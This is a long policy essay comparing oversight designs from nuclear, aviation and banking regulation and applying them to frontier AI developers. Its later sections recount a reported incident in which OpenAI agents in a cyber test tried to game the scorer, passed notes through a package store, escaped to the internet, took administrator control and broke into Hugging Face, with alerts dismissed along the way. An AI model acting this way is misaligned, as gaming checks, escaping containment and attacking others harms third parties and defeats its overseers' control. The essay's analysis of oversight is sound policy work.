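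*Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors that had waited longer for an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, even after controlling for many other factors. The longer reviews may have found problems, or those reactors may have been safer for some other reason.

Politics also caused some of the delay. Reviews took longer when state governments were more involved, and from the 1970s more liberal states were more likely to get involved. Delays unrelated to a reactor's quality would be a good test of whether scrutiny improves safety, but states may have intervened where they thought a plant was risky. The result is also more relevant to the FAA's approval of designs than to a resident inspector's daily rounds.

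### Twenty-five years of better results

The strongest evidence that American nuclear plants have become safer comes from the NRC itself. King compared several measures over the life of the Reactor Oversight Process.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Accident precursors | Yearly number fell about 60% over 25 years |
| Scrams | Yearly average since 2020 is about half that of 2000–2004 |
| White, Yellow and Red findings | Yearly average since 2015 is about 70% below that of 2000–2014 |
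| Performance indicators worse than Green | Yearly average for 2015–2024 is 86% below that of 2000–2014 |

A precursor is an event or equipment fault that the NRC judges to have increased the risk of a serious accident by more than a set amount. The number of precursors is probably the best of these measures, because the NRC's test for them has changed little since 2000. The fall in serious findings is harder to interpret. Part of it came from changes to the security ratings, and much of it came from modifications that made a given equipment failure less dangerous. Thirteen reactors closed during the period and four started or restarted, but the staff got essentially the same results when they counted per reactor.

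The NRC staff took these trends as evidence that plants now need less inspection. The NRC makes the same argument to the public, writing that good performance in areas such as radiation protection "warrants a reduction in regulatory burden". But the trends could also be evidence that inspection worked, since plants may perform well because they are inspected.

The trend can't show which is right, because every plant received roughly the same baseline inspection programme for 25 years. The data therefore contain almost no information about what happens when inspectors spend 38% less time at a plant. King accepts that these trends can't show exactly how many hours the NRC needs.

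King offers other reasons for the improvement, including better maintenance, more backup equipment and fewer places where a single fault can cause a shutdown. These are plausible, but they don't rule out inspection as a cause. A company might have added a backup pump on its own initiative, or because an inspector kept asking about the old one.

The staff's evidence on individual inspections has a similar weakness. They wanted to abolish the periodic team visit because it had produced none of the 12 White findings from the procedure on how plants correct their own problems. With so few White findings, that could have been chance. If the visits had produced a fifth of the procedure's 972 findings, and each finding had been equally likely to be White, there would have been about a 7% chance that none of the 12 came from a visit (0.8 to the 12th power). If they had produced a tenth, the chance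 would have been 28%. The count also leaves out anything a company fixed because it knew the team was coming.

### What the FAA learned from alternating weeks

The FAA came closer to running an experiment when it and Boeing issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA announced that it had seen "comparable production quality findings" from both, and it let Boeing issue all the certificates again.

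Alternating weeks is a good design because it avoids the main problem with the nuclear data. Who signed depended on the calendar, not on the condition of the aircraft, and Boeing and the FAA checked the same models from the same factories. If Boeing's staff had been much more lenient than the FAA's, a big enough comparison could have revealed it.

The FAA's announcement omitted information needed to judge the result: how many aircraft each side certified, what counted as a finding, how many findings there were, and how large a difference would have kept the FAA from returning the authority. These details matter because serious defects are rare. If each side had certified 150 aircraft and found no serious defects, the true rate on either side could still have been as high as about 1 in 50 (three divided by 150, the same rule of thumb that applies to the Navy's reactor record).

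If the FAA and Boeing each recorded only their own findings, similar totals could mean that both were equally careful, or that one was stricter but happened to inspect better aircraft. To tell which, the FAA would have had to recheck a random sample of the aircraft Boeing had certified, without knowing Boeing's results. Boeing also knew that it was being compared and could regain its authority by doing well, so its staff may have been unusually careful. The comparison can't show whether they will be as careful now that the FAA has stopped taking turns with Boeing.

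Even a perfect result would apply only to the final sign-off. Neither Boeing's nor the FAA's inspectors would have seen that bolts were missing behind a finished cabin wall, so both could have missed the defect and had equally good records. The comparison also can't show whether Boeing's employees should approve designs. An inspector checking aircraft against the approved design would have passed every 737 MAX with the original MCAS, whether employed by Boeing or the FAA.

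A comparable test for design approval would have the FAA secretly repeat a random sample of the findings Boeing's unit had already made, starting from the raw test data, and compare the conclusions. This would take much longer than checking a finished aircraft, and it would still miss errors in the FAA's own standards, such as the assumption that pilots react within four seconds.

### A study that would settle the question

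The NRC could use its inspection cuts to run the missing experiment on whether inspection improves safety. It would restore the old hours at a randomly chosen half of its sites and keep the new, shorter programme at the others. Random choice is essential because the worst plants would otherwise get the most inspection. Plants already in trouble could stay out of the study and receive extra inspections as usual.

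The NRC should not judge the result by the number of findings, since more inspection hours would produce more findings even if the plants were identical. Accident precursors would be a better measure, but they are rare. If the whole industry had ten a year, and the shorter programme raised the number by 50% at the half of the plants using it, it would take about ten years for the difference to stand out clearly from chance.

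A faster test would be to have a separate team inspect every site equally thoroughly after three years, without knowing which programme each site had received. The team would count faults that had existed for at least a year and that neither the company nor the regular inspectors had noticed. If the plants with fewer inspection hours had many more of these faults, the cuts would be doing harm, even if no accident had happened yet.

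The Union of Concerned Scientists (2013) proposed that after each near-miss, the NRC formally decide whether its ordinary inspections could and should have found the underlying problems sooner. Many of the near-misses in 2012 involved faults that had existed for years, and some for decades. These reviews would show which inspections are missing problems, but not how many problems inspectors prevent, because they would only examine faults that led to near-misses.

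The NRC could measure how much individual residents miss when residents visit other plants, which it says they sometimes do to look at problems with "fresh eyes". The visitor and the plant's own resident could each inspect the same systems and write a list before talking to each other. Suppose the resident lists 20 problems, the visitor lists 15, and ten are on both lists. The resident found two-thirds of the visitor's problems, so the resident's 20 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 30. Together they found 25, so they probably both missed about five. That estimate would be too low if both tended to miss the same problems, as two inspectors at Davis-Besse would have if neither had learned about boric acid.

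An AI developer could test its embedded evaluators more quickly, because it can plant faults without endangering anyone. A few people outside the evaluation team could hide faults, such as a monitor that skips some agents, in an isolated copy of the company's systems. One group of evaluators would look for them with full access to staff and records, and another would see only the documents an outside auditor normally gets. The difference in how many faults the two groups found would measure how much embedding adds to detection.

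This wouldn't show whether a developer behaves better when evaluators are present. To test that, the developer would have to place evaluators with randomly chosen teams and later have outsiders check all its teams for breaches of its own safety rules.

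## Who employs the overseer and what protects independence

An overseer who notices a problem must also be willing to report it, even if this annoys the people they work with every day. Each industry has rules to protect that willingness. Most guard against capture by the company, but few guard against pressure from the overseer's own superiors, which was also present in the MCAS and Davis-Besse cases.

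### The current rules

| | Limit on time | Personal and financial ties | Protection from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NRC resident inspectors** | Ten years at one site | No shares in listed nuclear companies; must tell managers about earlier relationships with plant staff | The plant can't choose or dismiss them |
| **OCC lead examiners at large banks** | Five years at one bank | One-year wait before taking a job there | The bank can't choose or dismiss them |
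| **FAA unit members** | None | The manufacturer employs them | Its supervisors break the law if they interfere |

Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), promotion at the same site doesn't restart a resident's ten-year limit. A regional administrator can postpone a winter departure until summer, but headquarters must approve any longer extension. Residents normally don't return to an old site, and can do so only after at least four years in other posts. The NRC also discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees. Federal ethics rules extend the ban on shares to inspectors' spouses and minor children.

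The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism", so an inspector who is hostile to a plant isn't objective either. Managers must assess each inspector's objectivity in writing every year, considering, for example, whether the inspector independently checks the company's information. Residents must also spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. The NRC gave itself a red rating for this outside experience in 2025, which Aird attributes to the government shutdown.

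An early NRC report to Congress described a second on-site inspector as the best protection against loss of objectivity. A colleague can notice when an inspector has started to make excuses for the plant. A second inspector helps less if both have the same gap in their training, as the residents at Davis-Besse did.

For banks, GAO's *Big bank regulators at risk of influence* (2019) reports that the OCC moves its lead examiners to a different large bank every five years and has other staff review findings before it sends the bank its conclusions. Under federal law, anyone who was a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last 12 months at the agency must wait a year before accepting pay from that bank or its parent company. The rule doesn't cover junior examiners, who can go to work for the bank immediately.

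FAA unit members can't have this kind of distance, so Congress tried to protect them inside the company. Since 2020, federal law has barred supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with a unit member's delegated work. Interference includes threats, harassment and assigning duties that conflict with that work. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop a unit member from talking to the agency. An OpenAI employee who wants to talk to an embedded evaluator has much less protection.

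### Why the NRC keeps relaxing its limit

In 1983 the NRC planned to move every resident at least once every five years. GAO objected that many might resign and that the rest would spend much of their time learning a new plant. If it takes one to two years to learn a plant, a resident is still learning for 20% to 40% of a five-year posting and 10% to 20% of a ten-year one. The NRC had concluded that residents generally weren't losing their objectivity, although GAO noted that it had little means of measuring this. GAO wanted the agency to encourage relocation without requiring it.

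The limit rose to seven years in 1997. That year the NRC (1997) reported that residents had less experience than in the past and that more had left the programme in each of the previous four years. The commissioners considered going back to five years but decided against it because of "the realities of the budget situation" (NRC, 1998). In September 2025 the commission raised the limit to ten years because the posts were still hard to fill. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, supported the change because he thought having to move every seven years discouraged people from taking the job.

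The NRC commissioners asked the staff to assess later how the change affects recruitment and retention, but not how it affects objectivity. The staff believe other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity, but these rely heavily on managers noticing it during visits and phone calls. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) had just criticised the agency for having two sets of guidance, one with a firm seven-year limit and the other allowing exceptions. It warned that this could create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

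The NRC could preserve much of an outgoing resident's knowledge, without letting residents stay longer, by having each successor arrive a full year early. It already allows overlaps of up to 12 months, and the NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) sets out how the two should hand over. With a seven-year limit, each post would need seven years of work for every six years covered, or about 17% more staff time. That would be difficult for an agency that can't fill its existing posts.

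### Undue pressure at Boeing

The best evidence that safeguards fail comes from Boeing. According to the House committee that investigated the 737 MAX, 39% of the unit members Boeing surveyed in 2016 said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Those numbers are worrying even though "potential" pressure could include fairly ordinary arguments about a deadline.

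In 2024 the expert panel found opportunities for retaliation, including through pay and the rankings that decide who gets furloughed. The panel thought this affected how well unit members could do their delegated work. A 2021 Senate report on whistleblowers had found that the FAA's own Boeing office believed undue pressure was continuing. According to the letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, the Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in October 2024 that Boeing had sent the FAA 34 allegations of undue pressure.

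The 34 allegations are hard to interpret. They could show that the pressure is common, or that unit members now trust the reporting system enough to use it. Boeing also investigates the complaints before the FAA sees them, so employees who distrust the company may not complain. An anonymous survey with the same questions as in 2016 would be more informative, particularly if the FAA ran it.

The law against interference protects a difficult engineer much better from a manager who shouts than from one who gives them a slightly smaller raise every year, because the engineer would have to prove the reason for the smaller raises. The FAA could address this by setting unit members' pay itself, or at least reviewing their raises and furlough rankings each year. This would cost little compared with employing them directly.

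### What happened to Carmen Segarra

A similar dispute arose at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, even though bank examiners work for a public agency. The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, as an examiner in 2011 and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. She says her superiors pressed her to change this conclusion and fired her in May 2012, after about seven months, because she refused. The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it based personnel decisions only on performance.

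Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts. In them, a superior urges her to soften the finding. The extracts don't establish whether the finding was right, since Goldman did have some written policies on conflicts, or whether she was dismissed because of the disagreement. The courts didn't decide either question. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit because the law she sued under protects people who report violations of laws and regulations, and the guidance she relied on wasn't a law or regulation.

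The usual safeguards would have made no difference, because Segarra was new, did not want to work for Goldman and was prepared to criticise it. If her account is correct, the problem was that several levels of colleagues preferred a milder conclusion. David Beim, a Columbia professor whom the New York Fed asked to examine its supervision after the financial crisis, had already found in 2009 that staff deferred too much to banks and hesitated to speak up. One person he interviewed said capture set in within three weeks on the job, which is too fast for even a one-year rotation to prevent.

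GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) looked at capture risk at the OCC and found that examination teams didn't have to document the internal debates or conversations with bankers that led to important decisions. The OCC also had no policy of checking its conflict-of-interest data when it chose a team. GAO made nine recommendations. The OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took neither position on the others, according to RegReport's *Over objections by bank regulator, GAO makes nine recommendations* (2019). GAO was reviewing the OCC's controls, so its report is not evidence that any particular examiner was captured, but capture will be very difficult to detect if examiners don't record their disagreements.

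### Whether familiarity makes people talk

An agency that discourages friendships between overseers and company staff, and moves overseers on to new posts, loses informal information as well as technical knowledge. An engineer may mention an odd test result over coffee to an overseer they know and trust, long before anyone is ready to write it down, but is unlikely to tell a stranger. Defenders of close contact also point out that an overseer and a company that will deal with each other for years both have reasons to be honest. If the company hides something, it can expect harder questions later.

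This is partly true, but companies can use it as leverage. In one of Segarra's recordings, examiners had just questioned Goldman about a transaction that her superior considered legal but shady. One of them worried that if they seemed too critical, Goldman would stop telling them about such deals, even though they had the legal power to demand the information. An overseer who goes easy on a company to keep it sharing information may learn a lot but fail to act on it.

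Workers who know an inspector won't necessarily report problems, as the small number of allegations from Davis-Besse showed. They probably care more about whether the inspector can protect them than about whether they like the inspector. A sensible compromise is to let overseers eat in the canteen and talk to anyone they like, but have someone more distant decide how serious a problem is. The OCC does part of this by reviewing findings separately, and the NRC does part of it by having regional managers oversee how an inspector's findings are rated.

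### Pressure from above

None of these rules protects an overseer from the government. On 13 June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner whom he had first appointed in his previous term. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said he had been fired without cause. A White House spokesperson replied that organisations are more effective "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" and that Trump had the right to remove people in his own executive branch. Hanson had voted for the ten-year limit the day before, so the administration did not impose that change over his objections.

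*DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear* (Camacho and Behr, 2025) describes a May 2025 meeting at the NRC. Three people with knowledge of the meeting said that Adam Blake, whom the administration's Department of Government Efficiency had placed at the agency, told its leaders to expect to approve new reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested. Two remembered him using the words "rubber stamp". All three spoke anonymously, and neither Blake nor the White House responded to questions about the remark.

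An Energy Department spokesperson pointed to Trump's executive order of 23 May, which bars the NRC from reopening safety questions that the two departments have settled unless new issues arise. The administration and its allies say that the NRC's slow reviews have held the industry back, and even the agency's defenders agree that small new reactors need a different kind of licensing. The NRC said it was working quickly to carry out the orders, and its chairman at the time, David Wright, promised senators that he would preserve its independence. The order openly narrows the NRC's review, but people still dispute whether officials also asked the agency to treat the rest of the review as a formality.

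This concerned the approval of new reactors, and there is no public evidence that anyone told a resident inspector to drop a finding. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General investigated a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed apparent violations inspectors had found at nuclear plants. It didn't substantiate the complaint, and found that the supervisor had sometimes changed position to agree with an inspector. But inspectors depend on the agency's leaders to act on their findings, and leaders who fear dismissal may be less willing to do so.

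Naval Reactors has stronger protection on paper, because neither of its two departments can dismiss the director alone. Leicht's proposal to use private AI evaluators instead of civil servants has the real advantage that the president can't fire them, though the developer may be able to.

### Who should pay AI evaluators

Bauer-Kahan is concerned that evaluators hold back so that companies will let them in again. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it depends on developers for access to their models. Accenture could lose both its fee and its other business with Anthropic.

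A company can fund its overseer without corrupting it, as the NRC shows. The NRC bills each plant for the hours its inspectors spend there, so it earns no more by being lenient, and the plant can't choose another regulator. Banks could sometimes switch regulators. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision by changing its legal form. That office was also funded by fees from the firms it supervised, and Congress abolished it after the financial crisis. AI developers currently have even more freedom, since they can simply hire a different evaluator.

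Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to bond ratings before 2008, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to put money into a common pool to pay evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. She also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge their work.

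An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives this proposal good support. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator to instead assign auditors at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central pool and recheck some of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

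But the law required Gujarat's plants to admit an auditor. If a developer could refuse its assigned evaluator, pooled funding would end the evaluator's dependence on the developer for money but not for access. Evaluators would need guaranteed access for a fixed period, long enough that a developer couldn't end it over a critical report. Payments into the pool would also have to be compulsory. If five developers paid equal shares, one could cut the budget by 20% by leaving.

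A pool also wouldn't stop an evaluator from having other business with a developer. That would need a separate ban, like the NRC's rule on shares. Developers could copy the banking rule and agree not to hire lead evaluators for a year after an assessment. This would make recruitment harder in a field with only a few dozen organisations, and evaluators barred from the best-paid jobs may want higher salaries. Limiting the hiring ban to lead evaluators and the developer they assessed would reduce both problems.

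A public agency with fee-funded inspectors would have firmer rights of access than a private pool, but the president could replace its leaders. The pool's board would be better protected from the president but more exposed to pressure from the pool's contributors. Having both would be more expensive, but a developer or politician who wanted to suppress a finding would then have to influence two organisations.

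### Finding out which safeguard matters most

The Gujarat experiment simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone rechecked their work, so it can't show which change mattered most. Pollution is also easy to measure again, whereas two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model is deceptive.

Developers and evaluators could separate the effects of who chooses evaluators and who pays them by using a set of old incidents whose seriousness everyone now accepts. Evaluators unfamiliar with the incidents would write reports on them. The developer would choose half of the evaluators, and an outside body would choose the rest. Within each half, the developer would pay some directly and a pool would pay the others. Researchers would compare the evaluators' private drafts with the reports they were willing to publish. If the serious problems were missing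 from the drafts, the evaluators would probably need better training or access. If the problems were in the drafts but not in the published reports, the evaluators would need more protection, and comparing the groups would show whether changing who pays or who chooses helped more.

The NRC could learn something similar from its new ten-year limit. An independent team could inspect sites where residents have served for one, five and nine years, and count the problems each resident had missed. If residents in their ninth year missed many more than those in their fifth, the old limit was worth its drawbacks. A record of how managers handled residents' concerns could reveal pressure from above and help to explain cases like Davis-Besse. If managers acted on fewer concerns after a change of leadership, moving residents around more often wouldn't help.

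## Which design fits an AI developer, tested on the Hugging Face attack

Each of the older designs depends on conditions in its own industry. The NRC can rate how serious a broken pump is because engineers agree on how to estimate the chance of core damage. The Federal Reserve can assign 15 to 20 people to one banking group because only eight groups get its closest supervision. Few of these conditions exist in frontier AI, although governments could create some of them fairly quickly.

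### Six conditions

| Condition | Designs that most depend on it | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed measure of danger | NRC inspectors, FAA designees | No |
| A technology that changes slowly | NRC inspectors, FAA designees | No |
| Few companies to oversee | NRC inspectors, bank examiners, Naval Reactors | Yes |
| A regulator with matching expertise | Naval Reactors, bank examiners | Not yet |
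| A licence the government can withdraw | NRC inspectors, FAA designees, bank examiners | No |
| A safe way to share secrets | All of them | Partly |

AI clearly meets only the condition about numbers. Khan counts about five frontier developers. If each had an examiner team the size of a big bank's, the government would need 75 to 100 people, fewer than the NRC's roughly 150 resident inspectors.

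But each company produces an enormous amount to check. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the attack on Hugging Face using about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, most of them extremely long. They had AI agents read most of the material, which used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits in six days. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

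AI models also change much faster than reactors or aircraft. Leicht notes that a week after GPT-6 Astra surprised its new users, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally to work on famous unsolved math problems. An overseer who had just learned how Astra behaves would already have been a model behind. A company's procedures probably change more slowly. Its rules on who may stop a test could stay the same through several models, so an overseer's knowledge of them would last longer.

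Most of the relevant expertise is in the AI companies and a few nonprofits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the field of outside assessors as "relatively nascent" and says they should complement rather than replace a company's own safety staff. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, but the field is small.

Without a licence to withdraw, governments mostly have to act after harm has occurred. California is seeking court orders against OpenAI, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to about $200,000 per defendant, although the state could try to prove many more violations.

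Evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an evaluator may need to hide its test questions from the developer, since a test loses its value if the company can prepare for it. In the Hugging Face investigation, sharing secrets privately worked better than publishing them. OpenAI gave the investigators complete reasoning text from over a thousand agents but allowed only 30 excerpts in the public report.

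Congress could create a licence with one law, but building a capable agency would take years. Developing a measure of danger might take longer, because researchers would first have to agree on what to measure. A design that has to work in 2027 therefore can't depend on a rating scale like the NRC's.

### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test because OpenAI and outside investigators have both published detailed accounts of it. OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August 2026, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research released the outside investigators' report the same day.

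OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test that measures how well models can break into software. It had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards and cut their test environment off from the internet. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave each other notes in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had solved the task honestly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

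| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for each other during training | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package store | An alert led responders to the notes and the test; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
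| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | After a second alert, responders found the takeover and shut the store down |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
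| 19 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's systems | A third alert; OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and then told the public |
| 29 July | | The outside investigators arrived |

Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

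Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's account that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. California's attorney general alleges something similar in the lawsuit. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

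Staff noticed the problem well before the attack. The two decisions that mattered most were the advice on 27 June to let the test continue and the restart on 7 July. By the restart, responders had removed the weakness that gave the agents control of the store. But the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood that the agents were communicating, though the responders to the June alert had found the notes. The model that drove the attack had also trained while the earlier notes and internet access were available, so it had practice at using them. After the restart, the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

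OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in. Paging someone sooner helps only if that person stops the test. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, which is a much more useful change. In August it was still working out which behaviours staff must escalate and who has the authority to stop a test.

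### What each overseer might have done

None of these overseers was at OpenAI that summer, so the comparison below can only suggest what they might have done, based on how they work elsewhere. It assumes that the government's overseers have their usual legal powers and that the contracted evaluator has terms like those OpenAI agreed to in November.

| Overseer | What they could have seen | Earliest useful day | Standard | Power |
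|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspector | The first alert and the decision to carry on | 29 June | OpenAI's own rule that the agents stay offline | Press managers to stop; call the agency |
| Designee | The plan for restarting the tests | 6 July | A published rule on containing agents | Refuse to approve the restart |
| Examiner team | A lack of clear rules for stopping a test | Any time before May | Whether the company manages risk competently | Demand a correction in writing |
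| Naval Reactors representative | The first alert | 27 June | Headquarters' own containment requirements | Have headquarters stop the test |
| Contracted evaluator | Notes in the training records | Perhaps 12 May | Claims agreed with OpenAI | Warn the company; publish later |

All three alerts came on a weekend, so a resident inspector would probably have read about the first one on Monday 29 June, 12 days before the break-in. The obvious question would have been why the test should continue after its agents had started communicating and moving around the network. A resident who followed both incidents would also have known more about them than some of OpenAI's leaders did, and could have asked before the restart whether anyone had dealt with the notes. Resident inspectors did similar work at Oconee and Browns Ferry. But at Davis-Besse, the residents accepted ordinary explanations for strange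 signs. OpenAI's on-call staff knew a lot about these systems and still thought the test could continue, so a resident might have agreed with them.

A designee would have had to approve the restart. By 6 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the package store, and a designee could reasonably have refused to certify the rebuilt system until someone tested it against the same agents. But the law would need to cover internal tests, because the model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The designee would have been an OpenAI employee, perhaps one of the people who thought the June test could continue.

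Examiners were the least likely to stop this attack. An in-depth examination takes six to twelve weeks, and only two weeks passed between the first alert and the break-in. Their best chance would have been earlier, if they had asked what on-call staff should do when an agent escapes its test environment and found that there was no clear answer. A team examining several developers might also have recognised the pattern, since Wijk and colleagues note that agents in other companies' incidents had set up similar message boards.

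Naval Reactors would have had the most power. Its representative would have reported the first alert the day it came, and headquarters could have ordered the test to stop without persuading OpenAI. Its habit of designing for the worst credible case might also have prevented the attack, because the engineers would have assumed that the package store could fail. Since the attack, OpenAI has also concluded that risky tests need several independent barriers. But OpenAI calls this the first known case of AI agents collectively attacking anyone without authorisation, and a government office would have had to foresee it before OpenAI's own experts did.

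A contracted evaluator might have seen the problem earliest. METR's current work covers a large training run, and someone reading similar records in May could have found the first notes two months before the break-in. But the outsiders arrived 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI planned for two days of on-site work, then invited them back twice.

The outsiders got more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and produced the best available account of why the agents attacked. But OpenAI chose a period starting on 26 June, which left out the notes and internet access in May. The terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its investigation, so the outsiders could explain the agents' reasoning much better than the staff's decision to let the test continue.

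METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In August the investigators couldn't run the main model, though OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their choices about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but even though they took no payment, they felt pressure to keep the company willing to cooperate. A resident inspector with a legal right to be on site would feel less of that pressure.

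### The Medicare portal

In another incident, OpenAI's models gained access to the Medicare portal in June 2026. IBTimes UK reports that California's complaint alleges the models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites that month. The article doesn't give the dates when OpenAI found out or told the Australian government, and without them nobody can judge whether OpenAI told the government promptly.

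A resident inspector could help establish the dates by reading the incident log, and the inspector's agency could contact the affected government directly. Examiners would learn of the incident too, but their work is confidential, so the public might never hear about it. A designee approves things beforehand, so disclosure would need a separate legal duty. Naval Reactors would get a report from its representative but could keep it secret. A contracted evaluator might know the facts but lack permission to tell the victim.

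Disclosure therefore depends less on which overseer a company has than on a clear deadline. The deadline should run from when staff first suspect that their agents have entered someone else's system, because a company could otherwise delay notice by investigating slowly. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it found evidence connecting them, which would satisfy such a deadline.

Earlier events might not have. On 26 May, agents created a repository on Hugging Face using login tokens that its users had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has no evidence that this was part of the later attack. But if OpenAI's staff had understood what was happening and told Hugging Face then, Hugging Face would have had more than six weeks to look for similar misuse.

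### Five answers

The best reason to put resident inspectors on site is that OpenAI's staff had already noticed the problem, but different people knew different parts of it. Someone who followed the company's incidents every day could have put the parts together and kept asking about them. The supervisors Wills and Bennett describe, or the private evaluators Leicht describes, could do much the same. The main objection is that an inspector must recognise which of many strange events matters, and OpenAI's own experts got this wrong in June.

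**Examiner teams.** Examiners would focus on a company's decision-making, which seems to have failed at OpenAI. They can also compare five companies that might not tell each other about their mistakes. But they are slow. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners failed to act even when the bank broke a specific rule, and AI examiners would have fewer rules to cite.

The government could delegate oversight to the developer's own employees, with strong public checks. A developer makes too many technical decisions for a government office to review them all, and an employee with a legal duty could refuse a risky test within hours. The government could approve these employees, hear their complaints directly and recheck a random sample of their decisions. The Boeing cases show how badly delegation can go when the checks are weak. The employees would also need published rules to certify against.

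A mixed design would divide oversight by task. Authorised employees would approve dangerous tests beforehand, outsiders on site would follow incidents, and a small government team would examine each company's decisions and compare the companies. Each group would do what it does best, and one might catch another's mistake. But this also divides responsibility, which Rickover thought would ruin any programme. FAA offices each had only part of the information about MCAS, and the same could easily happen here unless one official received every serious report and had the power to stop a test.

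Some people might prefer not to embed overseers until researchers can measure the danger. An official overseer without good standards could give the public false confidence, and the contracted pilot projects may show what to measure. This argument has some force, but the NRC had resident inspectors for more than twenty years before it had its colour ratings. Spotting the July attack would not have required subtle measurement, because agents that OpenAI had cut off from the internet were using it.

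The mixture seems the best fit for these cases, provided it has that official. It would be hard to build quickly, so a reasonable first step would be to give outsiders a legal right of access and require a company to pause a test after an escape until someone outside the test team agrees to restart it. Neither requires a way to measure danger, but both would need people capable of making the decision.

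### Evidence that could change the answer

The most useful evidence may already exist, because OpenAI reported the roughly 80 incidents to California's attorney general, according to IBTimes UK. For each one, an independent reviewer could record when someone first noticed it, who that person told and how long the agents kept running.

If staff noticed most of the incidents within a day but let the agents continue, OpenAI needs an overseer with the power to stop them. If nobody noticed for weeks, better automatic monitoring would probably help more than an inspector. If staff stopped the agents quickly whenever a written rule told them to, examiners who check that such rules exist would be worthwhile.

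The reviewer would also need to know how many similar alerts were false alarms. Suppose OpenAI's on-call staff had 500 alerts like the one on 27 June and correctly dismissed 499. The mistake would be understandable, and an inspector would probably have made it too. If they had only five alerts, letting the test continue would look much worse, and an outsider with time to investigate each one could have made a difference.

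The best evidence for delegation would come from having outsiders secretly recheck a sample of employees' decisions, as the FAA could do with Boeing's. If the outsiders nearly always agreed with the employees, even on projects close to launch, there would be less reason to keep the decision outside the company.

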